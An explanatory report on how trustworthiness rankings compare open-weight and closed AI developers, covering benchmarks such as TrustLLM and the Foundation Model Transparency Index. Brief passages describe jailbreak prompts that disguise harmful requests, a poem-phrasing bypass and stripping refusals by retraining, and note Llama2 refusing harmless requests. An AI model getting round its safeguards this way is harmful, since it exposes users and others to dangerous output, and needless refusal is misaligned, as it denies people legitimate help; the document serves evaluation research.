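# Transparency and Accountability in Trustworthiness Rankings of Open-Weight and Proprietary AI Developers

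## What open-weight, transparent, accountable and trustworthy mean

Trustworthiness rankings order the companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by how much they deserve trust. Researchers mainly either grade a model's replies to test prompts or count the gaps in what its developer has published about its training data, safety tests and rules for users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, while a proprietary, or closed, model is available only through its developer's service. Much of the argument about these rankings is over whether that difference matters for trust.

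Disclosure scores and safety benchmarks can rank the same companies in opposite orders. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), includes both kinds of results in one chapter. On the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which scores developers on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators, IBM has 95 points and OpenAI has 35. On Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a set of five benchmarks that test for social bias, dangerous answers and needless refusals, among other things, OpenAI's closed model o3 scores 0.98 out of 1, and IBM's Granite 4.0 Small, whose weights anyone can download, scores 0.91.

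The swap is real, but the two gaps differ greatly in size. The disclosure gap is huge, at 60 points out of 100. The HELM Safety gap of 0.07 is small, because most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98, and Stanford HAI doubts that the tests can still tell the leaders apart. The scores also cover different IBM models, since the FMTI team assessed Granite 3.3, an earlier release. The two results are compatible because the disclosure score measures what a company tells the public, while the safety score measures how a model answers. Calling both "trustworthiness" obscures that difference.

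### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds to a prompt. Large models have hundreds of billions of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, retrain it and study its internal computations.

With a closed model, outsiders never get that file. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is a prominent current example. In mid-November 2026 it took first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of model capability, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). Users of such a product interact with a system rather than a bare model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text, puts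 it through a hidden procedure and returns text. The procedure may contain several language models, along with filters, web search and instructions that the user cannot see.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. For example, the Chinese technology company Alibaba released the open-weight model Qwen3.5 397B, which has 397 billion parameters, in 2026. Michaelov and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition that also requires the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units a model processes), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model and obtain the probability it gives to every possible next unit of text.

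None of this obliges the developer to release the training data or the training code, and both usually stay secret. The September edition of Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for in open-source AI. People often call these models "open source", but "open-weight" is more accurate.

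A fully open model comes with its weights, all or most of its training data, and its training pipeline. The newest example is Olmicro, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. *Introducing Olmicro*, of 30 November 2026, presents five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with the training code, evaluations and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Ai2 also released the training data. A year earlier, in *Olmo 3*, Ai2 had done the same for a larger family and promised that users could trace the models back to their training data. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and gave away the weights, data and code.

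These three examples differ in more than openness. The largest Olmicro model has less than a hundredth of the parameters of Qwen3.5 397B, and all five Olmicro models are base models, which nobody has yet tuned to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. A careless comparison of "open" with "closed" models can therefore end up measuring differences in size or tuning instead.

### Transparency is not the same as openness

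*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes transparency, meaning public access to information, from openness, meaning public access to at least a model's weights, though writers on AI often use the two terms interchangeably. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), which shares four authors with the Index, also applies the terms to different things. It calls a model "open" when the public can get its weights, and a company "transparent" when it tells the public a good deal about how it works.

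Open weights and transparency don't always go together. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, offers its Palmyra X5 model only through an interface, so outsiders can't download it. But Writer has published how much computing power, energy and water the final training run used, and what the model cost to build (between seven and eight million dollars, mostly for computing). Wan and colleagues gave it the second-highest score in the index. Alibaba, by contrast, released the weights of Qwen 3 and described the model's architecture, but earned no points for disclosing the risks it had considered, how people use the model, or how it monitors for problems after release.

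Some of that contrast may come from how the FMTI team collected its information. Writer prepared a report for the index, but Alibaba did not, so the researchers had to search for its disclosures, some of which were in Chinese. Alibaba may also do more than it discloses, such as running safety tests without publishing them. But transparency is about what the public can find out, and the two companies still differ by that standard.

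Releasing a model's weights is not enough to make its developer transparent, because the weights are only the end product of development. Researchers can use them to measure the model's size and study its behavior, but not to find out who labeled the training data and for what pay, how much electricity the training used, which risks the company considered and dismissed, or how many people now rely on the model. Only the developer knows most of this, and it can choose whether to disclose it.

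### Three things that go by the name of transparency

The FMTI mainly covers **corporate disclosure**, meaning a company's statements about what it did. Its indicators range from the top five sources of web data to the policy on protecting whistleblowers.

**Access to components** means that people can obtain the components themselves. The Artificial Analysis Openness Index, which Stanford HAI presents alongside the FMTI in its chapter on responsible AI, comes closer to measuring this. It scores a model from 0 to 100 on how freely people can obtain and license its weights and how much the developer has disclosed about its training method and data. Artificial Analysis calls the method and data parts of the score "transparency", so its "openness" includes some transparency, whereas Wan and colleagues keep the two separate. Anyone comparing the two indices has to account for these different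 definitions.

A company can describe the size and language mix of its training data without letting anyone see the data. It can also publish the whole dataset without disclosing how it paid the people who wrote parts of it. The FMTI has separate indicators for the size of the data and for whether a third party has direct access to it. This access need not be public. Stanford HAI's definition of "transparency and auditability" includes the ability of *authorized* parties to inspect a system and reconstruct how its makers trained it, and a confidential audit would satisfy that part without any public disclosure.

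Another kind of transparency is **a model's explanation of its own outputs**, which Stanford HAI lists separately as explainability. Its example is a fraud-detection tool that shows an investigator which features of a payment triggered the alert. For language models, this kind of transparency is unreliable because the explanation is itself generated text. Michaelov and colleagues describe a doctor who asks a model for the most likely diagnosis and then for the probability of the second and third most likely. The model will give figures, but they may not match the probabilities it actually assigns, because a language model cannot look those up. Someone with the weights can compute them directly, while someone with only a chat window has to rely on the model's answer.

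A closed model from a secretive company could give clear and plausible explanations, and publishing everything about how a model was built doesn't guarantee that its explanations are any good. When a study finds a model "transparent", readers therefore need to check whether it tested the company's disclosure or the model's explanations.

### Accountability needs somebody to answer to

The most useful definition of accountability here comes from public administration. Mark Bovens's 2007 article *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. These can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as damaging publicity.

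Suppose a company posts a model's weights, and a researcher downloads them and discovers that the model gives dangerous instructions whenever a user phrases the request as a poem. She can publish the finding, but the company can ignore her. It does not owe her an explanation, she cannot summon its executives, and it need not face any consequences. Newspapers or customers might take up the story and act as an informal forum, which might put some pressure on the company to respond. But that pressure would come from public attention, which a leaked memo about a closed model could also attract.

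Google was late in publishing a model card (a short document on a model's properties and tests) and a technical report for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI reports that British lawmakers then scrutinized the company because it had publicly committed to releasing such documents. Google was the actor, and the lawmakers were a forum that could question it and express displeasure. The forum was weak because breaking a public commitment does not carry a penalty in the way that breaking a law does. Gemini 2.5 was a closed model throughout, but the lawmakers could ask about the documents without access to its weights.

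A company can also be accountable to a regulator without being transparent to anyone else, for example when it shows the regulator its records in confidence and risks a fine if they are false.

Open weights also make it harder to identify the actor. After a release, another firm can retrain the model, remove its refusals and sell access to the result. If harm follows, a forum has to decide whose conduct to judge. Stanford HAI describes the division of responsibility between AI developers and their customers as unsettled in general, and releasing the weights adds more parties who might be responsible.

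"Accountability" is also used more loosely. Stanford HAI's definition requires a clear assignment of responsibility, including operational ownership, decision rights and legal liability. Most of that identifies the actor, and liability adds a court as the forum. Wan and colleagues' three "accountability" indicators cover a body that reviews a model before release, protection for whistleblowers, and commitments to governments. They award these points for disclosure, so a company can earn the review point by showing that a review body exists, whether or not that body has ever delayed a launch. This transparency about accountability is useful, but a high score on these indicators cannot show that anyone has held the company to account.

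### Trustworthy models and trustworthy companies

Trustworthiness is the quality of deserving trust. It differs from being popular or widely used, because people can be wrong about what to trust. Philosophers and the people who write AI standards disagree about whether transparency is part of trustworthiness or only a way of finding out who has it. Behavioral safety is a narrower idea. It means how safely a model responds to test prompts, regardless of what anyone knows about how its developer made it.

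The rankings also differ in what they rank. A benchmark such as HELM Safety scores one version of a model. Michaelov and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot separate a closed product's language model from the filters and hidden instructions around it, so the score applies to the whole system as it stood on the day of the test. The FMTI scores a company. Wan and colleagues argue that the field has concentrated on measuring the technology and needs to measure companies more, because companies make the decisions that shape the technology.

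Many of the FMTI's indicators concern one flagship model per developer, and the FMTI also classifies the developer as open or closed based on that model. OpenAI counts as closed because its flagship was o3, although it has also released the weights of gpt-oss-120B.

A composite score, which weights several measures and combines them into one number, has to combine measures of models with measures of companies, so somebody must choose which model represents each company. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, uses HELM Safety results as one of its indicators. It chose Qwen3-Max to represent Alibaba, but HELM Safety had not tested that model, so Alibaba has no score on that indicator. Stanford HAI's chart does include a result for another Alibaba model, the open-weight Qwen3 235B. Qwen3-Max is also closed, while Wan and colleagues class Alibaba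 as an open developer because of Qwen 3. Depending on the model chosen, a composite could therefore count Alibaba as open or closed, and include or lack a safety score for it, whatever weights it used.

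## Behavioral benchmarks: what TrustLLM lists and what it scores

TrustLLM is a benchmark that ranks language models on trustworthiness by grading their replies to test prompts. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that proprietary models generally did better than open-weight ones. The models tested are now long out of date. The benchmark is still relevant to this report because its definition of trustworthiness includes transparency and accountability, but its scores cover neither.

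### Eight dimensions, six of them scored

Sun and colleagues reviewed 600 papers to work out what makes a language model trustworthy. They settled on eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness (steady performance on messy or unfamiliar input), privacy, machine ethics, transparency and accountability. They define a trustworthy model as one that reflects all eight.

TrustLLM then assembled tests for the first six and evaluated 16 models on more than 30 datasets. The four proprietary models were OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2, and ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu. The other twelve were open-weight models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, including three sizes of Meta's Llama2. TrustLLM discusses transparency and accountability in a chapter each, but has no prompts, metrics or scores for either.

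TrustLLM does not score these two dimensions, citing "the difficulty of benchmarking transparency and accountability". The conference version, *Position: TrustLLM* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gives the same reason. TrustLLM therefore provides no evidence that open-weight developers are ahead or behind on either dimension.

This is easy to miss in later summaries. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of the TrustNLP research workshop, lists all eight dimensions as part of TrustLLM's evaluation framework, then immediately mentions that TrustLLM benchmarked over a dozen models. A reader could reasonably assume that every dimension has a score.

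*Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness in the research literature. Transparency was among the most common dimensions, along with explainability and reliability, so leaving it out is not a minor omission.

### From a false premise to a rank

TrustLLM's truthfulness dimension, for example, has six separate rankings. One covers whether a model notices a false statement in a user's question, which Sun and colleagues call adversarial factuality.

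Each prompt in this test contains a false claim followed by a related question. One is a claim that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, followed by a question about its depth. A good answer corrects the claim by naming the Pacific as larger, instead of just giving the depth. Sun and colleagues wrote dozens of these prompts by hand and had GPT-4 generate more, for a total of 209 on subjects from biology to finance. They tried to keep the errors plausible, because any model would reject an obviously false claim, such as Everest being the world's lowest mountain.

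All 16 models answered the prompts. GPT-4 read each reply alongside the false statement and judged whether the reply had corrected it. A model's score is the percentage of false statements it corrected, and this score determines its rank. The published ranking card shows only the top eight places.

GPT-4 came first with 81.3%. Two open-weight models, Llama2-70b and Microsoft's WizardLM-13b, tied for second with 79.4%. PaLM 2 scored 27.3%. With 209 prompts, the gap between first and second place is four answers. The models ran at a setting that makes their output vary, so a second run could easily reverse the order. GPT-4 also helped write the questions and graded all the answers, including its own, which may have favored it.

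A high rank on this task doesn't guarantee one on the others. GPT-4 placed thirteenth of 16 on a test of whether models change their opinions to suit what users say about themselves. ChatGLM2, a small open-weight model from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, came first on the test for hallucination, or stating invented facts. So TrustLLM has no single top model even for truthfulness, and its ranking card gives only places on individual tasks.

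In each task, the tester sends a model many prompts, grades each reply, and averages the grades. *Calibrating Trustworthiness* (2026), a study of language models in education, notes that such averages are better suited to comparing models than to judging a single response. They also can't measure a company's conduct toward its workers or regulators, because a tester can't sample that conduct by prompting a model.

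### The proprietary lead and its exceptions

Sun and colleagues concluded that proprietary models tend to do much better than most open-weight ones. They called this a serious concern, because anyone can download an open-weight model and build it into a product.

One of TrustLLM's safety tests used 1,300 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Some asked for the answer in a particular format, for example, and others hid the request among innocent tasks. GPT-4 refused 91.4% of them, while Baichuan-13b, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Baichuan, refused 25%.

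But the best result in the test came from an open-weight model, Llama2-70b, which refused 97.4%. The two smaller Llama2 models also beat GPT-4. PaLM 2, a proprietary model, refused only 48.6%, a lower rate than all but one of the open-weight models.

The published rates average 81% for the four proprietary models and 73% for the twelve open-weight ones. This modest difference depends heavily on a few models. Without the three Llama2 models, the open-weight average falls to 65%. Without PaLM 2, the proprietary average rises to 92%. There is a good case for leaving PaLM 2 out, because Sun and colleagues tested it in an unusual configuration. They had switched off its safety restrictions, which were causing it to return many empty replies.

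The fairness tests have a similar pattern. When Sun and colleagues showed the models stereotyped sentences and asked whether they agreed, the open-weight Oasst-12b agreed with 72% of them and GPT-4 with under 2%. Llama2-13b had the lowest rate, 0.5%.

Who trained a model and how much effort they put into safety thus predicted its behavior better than whether its weights were public. Meta had put Llama2 through extensive safety training, while several of the other open-weight models were small research projects. Differences in general capability may also explain some of the gap, and part of the Llama2 models' safety score came from a tendency to refuse requests, including harmless ones. All the tests were in English, which Sun and colleagues acknowledge may have biased the results for Chinese models.

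### A separate call to publish safety techniques

In TrustLLM, Sun and colleagues recommend that developers be open about their models and the techniques they use to make those models trustworthy. Other developers could then adopt and improve the techniques, and researchers could work out which ones are effective.

Sun and colleagues give the example of ERNIE, which did well on many of the safety tests although Baidu had not disclosed how it achieved this. ERNIE refused 94.9% of the jailbreak prompts, and Llama2-7b refused 94.5%. Sun and colleagues had little information about ERNIE's safety beyond its refusals, but they could report that Meta trained Llama2 on examples of safe answers, used human feedback, and had a large team try to provoke unsafe replies.

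That difference matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to know why the refusals work and when they might fail, though someone choosing between two chatbots might not care about it. Yet TrustLLM did not penalize ERNIE for Baidu's secrecy or reward Llama2 for Meta's disclosure, because the recommendation is not part of its scoring.

### What TrustLLM means by the two unscored dimensions

Sun and colleagues define transparency as how much information about an AI system and its outputs is available to the people interacting with it. This definition only partly overlaps with the corporate disclosure that the FMTI measures. Many of the FMTI's indicators, such as those on energy use or the pay of data workers, have little to do with a model's users or with any particular output.

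Much of TrustLLM's discussion of transparency concerns outputs. It contrasts decision trees, an older kind of AI whose reasoning a person can follow from start to finish, with large neural networks, which nobody can read in this way. It then describes two routes to greater transparency. Developers can document their models and datasets, which is a form of disclosure, or make a model's decisions easier to follow, for instance by having it write out intermediate steps before its answer. The second route explains outputs but discloses nothing about the company. In their recommendation on safety techniques, Sun and colleagues also give open-sourcing, which Wan and colleagues would call openness, as an example of transparency.

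TrustLLM describes transparency as hard to test, partly because of this breadth. It notes that the term has no universally accepted definition and that different situations call for different amounts of transparency. It also argues that publishing information is not enough, because the intended readers have to understand it. A hospital's auditor and a patient would need quite different documents about the same medical chatbot, so an evaluator would have to decide whose needs count.

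These are good objections to a single universal transparency score, but part of transparency can still be measured. The FMTI team had already scored companies in 2023, and it made the job manageable by asking whether information was public rather than whether readers understood it. TrustLLM's method is a more basic obstacle. A tester can ask a model what data its developer used, but checking the reply requires the documents or the data, which make the reply unnecessary.

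Accountability has a different problem because Sun and colleagues use the word for two things. They define it as an obligation to inform an authority about one's conduct and justify it, but at one point they apply this to the model itself, writing that language models should "autonomously provide explanations and justifications for their behavior". A benchmark could roughly test that by asking a model to defend its answers and grading the defense, but it would again be grading explanations. Nobody can impose consequences on a model in the way that Bovens's definition requires, because it has no job or money to lose.

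Most of the accountability chapter is instead about companies and people. It borrows four barriers that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 for computer systems in general:

- So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is at fault. For a language model, they include the engineers, the writers of the training text, and users whose feedback goes into later versions.
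- Everyone expects software to have bugs, and a language model's errors usually come without any warning message.
- People blame the computer. A user who gets a false answer tends to conclude that "the AI" was wrong and looks no further.
- Companies own their systems but disclaim liability for them. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes is an example, and Sun and colleagues argue that such notices should not release a company from its obligations.

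Bovens's account is also difficult to apply to language models, according to the chapter. American law protects online platforms from liability for what other people post, and legal scholars disagree about whether that protection extends to text a model generates. Heavy liability could hurt small developers more than large ones. These questions depend on courts, contracts and regulators, which would treat two companies differently even if their models gave identical answers. A tester therefore cannot settle them by prompting a model.

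### How other suites handle transparency and accountability

*DecodingTrust* (2023), which predates TrustLLM, covers eight perspectives on trustworthiness: toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. It does not list transparency or accountability, so readers have no reason to expect scores for them. It focused on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both closed models, and found that GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy on standard tests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks, possibly because it followed misleading instructions more precisely.

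Members of the TrustLLM team built a successor called TrustGen, which also includes transparency and accountability in its principles but does not score either. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, propose eight guidelines for trustworthy AI. Under one, developers should tell users what a model is for and where its limits lie, and be transparent about information that may contribute to trustworthiness. Under another, developers must be identifiable and answer for their models' behavior, with audits to enforce this. TrustGen scores language models on seven dimensions, six shared with TrustLLM and a new one called "advanced AI risk".

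The transparency guideline is also weaker than what the team asked for a year earlier. In 2024 they called a thorough understanding of how a model works, including its parameters and architecture, the cornerstone of research. Under the 2025 guideline, developers need not publish the architecture or the details of the training data. Huang and colleagues support this exemption by citing an article of the EU's AI Act that requires authorities to keep the information they obtain confidential. That is an odd basis, because regulators can keep information confidential only after companies have handed it over. The article therefore fits private accountability to a regulator better than it fits a general right to keep secrets.

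In TrustGen's behavioral tests of language models from 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average, 82.75 out of 100, and the open-weight Llama-3.1-70B had 82.41. Huang and colleagues concluded that open models no longer deserved their reputation for being untrustworthy. That conclusion is plausible, but the exact averages should be treated with caution. In the published table, 16 of the 19 models have the same score for privacy as for fairness, to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. The averages include these scores, so the 0.34-point gap between o1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't show that o1-mini behaved better.

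COMPL-AI takes another approach and measures transparency by testing models. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the requirements of the EU's AI Act into technical ones, matches them with existing benchmarks and uses these to evaluate 12 language models. According to the test list in *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), the transparency category includes "Disclosure of AI Presence", with a test called "Denying Human Presence" that checks whether a model denies being human. The category also includes traceability, which COMPL-AI tests by looking for watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-made. TrustLLM discusses watermarks too, but under accountability.

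The same category includes HumanEval, which tests how well a model writes code, presumably because the law expects providers to report what their systems can do and benchmark results are one way to do that. But a company doesn't become more transparent when its model gets better at programming. Readers can tell whether a "transparency" score from a suite like this is comparable to an FMTI score only by looking at the individual tests.

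### What a prompt test can show about a developer

It is worth testing whether a model admits to being an AI, because people can come to harm if they believe they are confiding in a person. A pass is also some evidence about the developer, since models learn from human writing and may well imitate a human unless someone trains or instructs them not to.

The evidence shows little beyond this. A company could pass while keeping its training data, safety tests and internal rules secret, and a fully open model could fail for reasons unrelated to disclosure. An Olmicro base model, for example, just continues the text it receives, so it might well answer a question about being human as a human would.

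If another firm has retrained an open-weight model to pose as a human companion, a failure mainly reflects that firm's conduct. Open weights complicate watermark tests too. As Sun and colleagues explain, a common watermarking method slightly raises the probability of certain words each time the model picks the next one. A company that runs a closed model can apply this to everything its service produces, but people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can leave it out. A watermark test may therefore favor closed services, even though it counts toward "transparency".

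Prompting a model can occasionally reveal something about how its developer built it. TrustLLM includes a privacy test based on a public collection of Enron emails, and nearly all the models leaked some information from it. When a model correctly completes an obscure private email address, its training data very likely contained that address. A model that leaks nothing may still have been trained on the emails and learned to refuse. A leak also doesn't show whether the developer knew about the emails, tried to filter them out, or told anyone about them.

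COMPL-AI's paper acknowledges a related limit, noting that providers might be able to show greater compliance with the AI Act by giving regulators currently proprietary information. Because that information is in company files, evaluators who want to compare developers on disclosure have to examine what the companies publish or hand over.

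## Disclosure audits: the Foundation Model Transparency Index from 2023 to 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index makes this comparison for developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that they and others build products on. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT published the third and latest edition, which Stanford HAI announced on 9 December 2025. No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026.

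The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. In all three editions, developers of open-weight models scored higher on average than developers of closed models.

### From 100 questions to one score

Each of the 100 yes-or-no indicators is worth one point, and releasing a model's weights earns only one point. In 2025, 34 upstream indicators covered the resources used to build a model, such as data, labor, computing power and electricity. Another 30 covered the model itself and its release. The remaining 36, the downstream indicators, covered its use and effects, including how many people use it and how the company enforces its rules.

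Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers for the 2025 edition, and seven agreed to write their own reports. The researchers wrote reports on six others they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia also declined but were not scored. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

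The index also leaves out non-profits and universities, because their practices differ from those of businesses. That excludes Ai2, whose Olmo models are fully open. The "open" group in the index therefore contains only commercial developers, and in 2025 IBM was the only one that released code outsiders could use to train and run its model.

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index selected each developer's flagship from the models available in May, based on how much the company spent on the model, how capable it is and how much it affects society. The seven participating companies then had four weeks, or up to six on request, to answer all 100 questions. Their answers could make information public for the first time.

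For the other six companies, the researchers searched websites, technical papers, code repositories and regulatory filings. They also ran an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, over the same kinds of sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on 8. It also returned much that only looked relevant, so the researchers checked its findings and set every score themselves.

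Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions, compared with about 85% in each earlier edition. This is good agreement, since two people awarding points at random, at the same rate as the scorers, would agree only a little over half the time. The scorers discussed the 138 decisions on which they disagreed until they reached a consensus.

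Each company then received its provisional scores and had a week to send a first response. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators on average, and the average score rose by 9.7 points, nearly a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points. This process gives a fairer score to companies with good but scattered documentation, but it also favors companies whose staff have time to contest their scores.

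The final score is the unweighted total of points, so publishing a model's carbon emissions counts as much as publishing its terms of use. The researchers still influence how much each subject counts, because they decide how many questions to ask about it. In 2025 they asked 12 questions about how companies acquire training data and three about accountability mechanisms.

### How IBM earned a point that DeepSeek missed

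One upstream indicator, "Crawling", concerns crawlers, the programs that companies use to collect web pages automatically. The researchers ask companies to name the crawler and explain how a website's owner can opt out. According to the scoring notes, the answer should also cover whether and how the crawler respects robots.txt, a file that lists the pages on a website that crawlers should leave alone. The researchers give companies an example of a satisfactory answer.

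IBM said its crawler often uses the name IBMCrawlerBot and checks robots.txt for every address, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. This answered both parts of the question, so IBM received the point.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, did not submit a report, so Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records what the researchers found instead. The documentation for an older DeepSeek model mentioned "self-collected data respecting robots.txt" but did not name the crawler. Someone had asked for the name on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but had received no reply, and DeepSeek got no point. The name matters because website owners need it to write a rule that blocks that particular crawler.

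The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives no partial credit. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained its base model on web pages and e-books, but did not make clear whether it had crawled the material itself or taken it from existing datasets, so it got a zero for its data acquisition methods. Withholding partial credit makes the scores easier to reproduce, but a company that discloses something vague gets the same score as one that discloses nothing.

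Developers earn points for what they disclose, and the scorers don't test whether the disclosures are true. For example, they did not check whether IBM's crawler obeys robots.txt, although website owners could look for violations in their own server logs. Some disclosures are easier to check. IBM reported the computing time for its final training run and the number of calculations per hour, and multiplying the two gives the total it claims, 5.66 × 10²³ calculations. But that figure is for Granite 3.0 8B, and IBM's flagship in the index is Granite 3.3.

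Since 2025, a company can also earn points on some indicators without disclosing the information, either by explaining that it doesn't have it and naming who does, or by explaining that a contract forbids disclosure. IBM got a point for its payments to data suppliers even though it said that its contract with one of them, Webhose, kept the terms secret. Its sentence about Webhose matches the example in the researchers' template almost word for word. The rule is reasonable, because a company that rents its computers may not know how much electricity they used, but it means that IBM's 95 points don't all represent facts about how it built its model.

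A single statement can earn a company several points. IBM's statement that it had acquired no new human-made training data earned three, covering the sources of such data, the instructions given to workers, and their pay and protections. Its statement that it doesn't train on customers' data earned two more. A company that hires thousands of people to write training examples would have to publish far more to get the same three points. The score therefore depends partly on how a company builds its model, as well as on how much it discloses.

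### The 2023 and 2024 editions

The first edition of the index, in October 2023, scored ten companies on 100 indicators using public information that the researchers had collected. The companies could dispute their scores. The average was 37. Meta came first with 54 points, and Amazon came last with 12. At least one company earned a point on 82 of the indicators, so it was possible to disclose most of the information.

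Three of the ten developers, Meta, Hugging Face and Stability AI, had open-weight flagship models. All three scored well above the average and ahead of Google, which scored 40. They must therefore have averaged at least 45, and the seven closed developers at most about 34. OpenAI, with 48, was the only closed developer in the leading group.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published that May, scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, but according to Wan and colleagues, companies now had to submit reports, which could include previously unpublished information. On average, they disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators. For AI21 Labs, Writer and the German company Aleph Alpha, new disclosures accounted for roughly half of all their points.

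The average jumped to 58 and the top score to 85. Much of the new information concerned computing power, the enforcement of usage rules, and human labor, which several companies clarified they didn't use. The public could now read this information, but a company that disclosed more because a researcher asked may not have become more open in general. Later results suggest that some of the gains were fragile.

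An open-weight developer again came first and a closed one last, but the gap between the groups' averages was smaller. Some closed developers had more room to improve because their earlier scores were very low. Amazon rose from 12 to 41, while Meta, an open developer, rose from 54 to 60. Mistral, whose flagship then was the open-weight Mistral 7B, scored 55, so two of the best-known open developers were close to the overall average of 58. Open developers still had a clear lead on the upstream indicators.

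### The 2025 scores

The third edition covers 13 companies, and four of them were new to the index: Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney.

| Developer | Flagship model | Weights | Author of the initial report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
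| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
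| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

The average score is 40.69. The five open developers average 50.0 and the eight closed ones 34.9. The open group also leads in each of the three domains, with its largest lead in upstream. However, the closed group has the higher median, at 37 points compared with 32 for the open group, which is DeepSeek's score.

IBM has the highest score in the index's history. It earned every upstream point, and on six of the 100 indicators it was the only company to earn a point. Midjourney and Mistral earned no upstream points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned three at most.

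Companies disclosed the least about what went into their models, earning 27% of the upstream points on average, compared with 46% for the model and 49% downstream. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing power the final training run used. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model, though such overlap can inflate scores. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk evaluations when they released the model.

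Companies often give reasons for keeping information secret. Google argues that precise figures for computing power, combined with other technical details, could help competitors work out its methods and help attackers reverse-engineer its models. Anthropic cites competitive advantage and intellectual property on 27 indicators. These are serious arguments for some of the technical indicators, and the developers of the models that probably used the most computing power tend to be the most secretive. The arguments are much weaker for omissions like those in the privacy policies of Google, Amazon and Meta, which don't explain whether or how the company removes a user's data from its training data on request.

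Some passages in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) give figures that differ from those in the table. One puts Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but the average of 40.69 is correct only if they scored 46 and 31. The paper also reports that Meta lost 29 points, which fits a fall from 60 to 31. Another passage gives an average of 82.5 for the open developers IBM and AI21 Labs and 25.3 for the other three open developers, but the published scores average 80.5 and 29.7.

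These errors don't change the order of the companies, but a similar one affects a finding. Wan and colleagues report that established technology firms scored higher than startups, averaging 46.4 points to 35.6. They list xAI among the established firms but seem to have left it out of that group's average. With xAI included, the averages are nearly equal, at 41.0 and 40.4.

### Comparing one year with another

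The researchers changed most of the indicators before the score fell from 58 to 41, so the drop may not mean that transparency collapsed. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were adapted from older ones, and 9 stayed the same.

Many of the adapted indicators became stricter. A company could previously earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for after the model's initial training. To get credit for a reproducible evaluation, it has to publish the code and prompts.

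Even a question that barely changed can have new conditions. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), IBM earned the point for data size by reporting 2.5 trillion tokens, or units of text. The 2025 notes add that the figure must exclude data that the company acquired but never used in training.

Other changes made points easier to get. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each type, and they get credit for explaining why information is unavailable. The researchers clearly meant to make the index stricter overall, but nobody has rescored the 2024 disclosures by the 2025 rules, so the size of the effect on scores is unknown.

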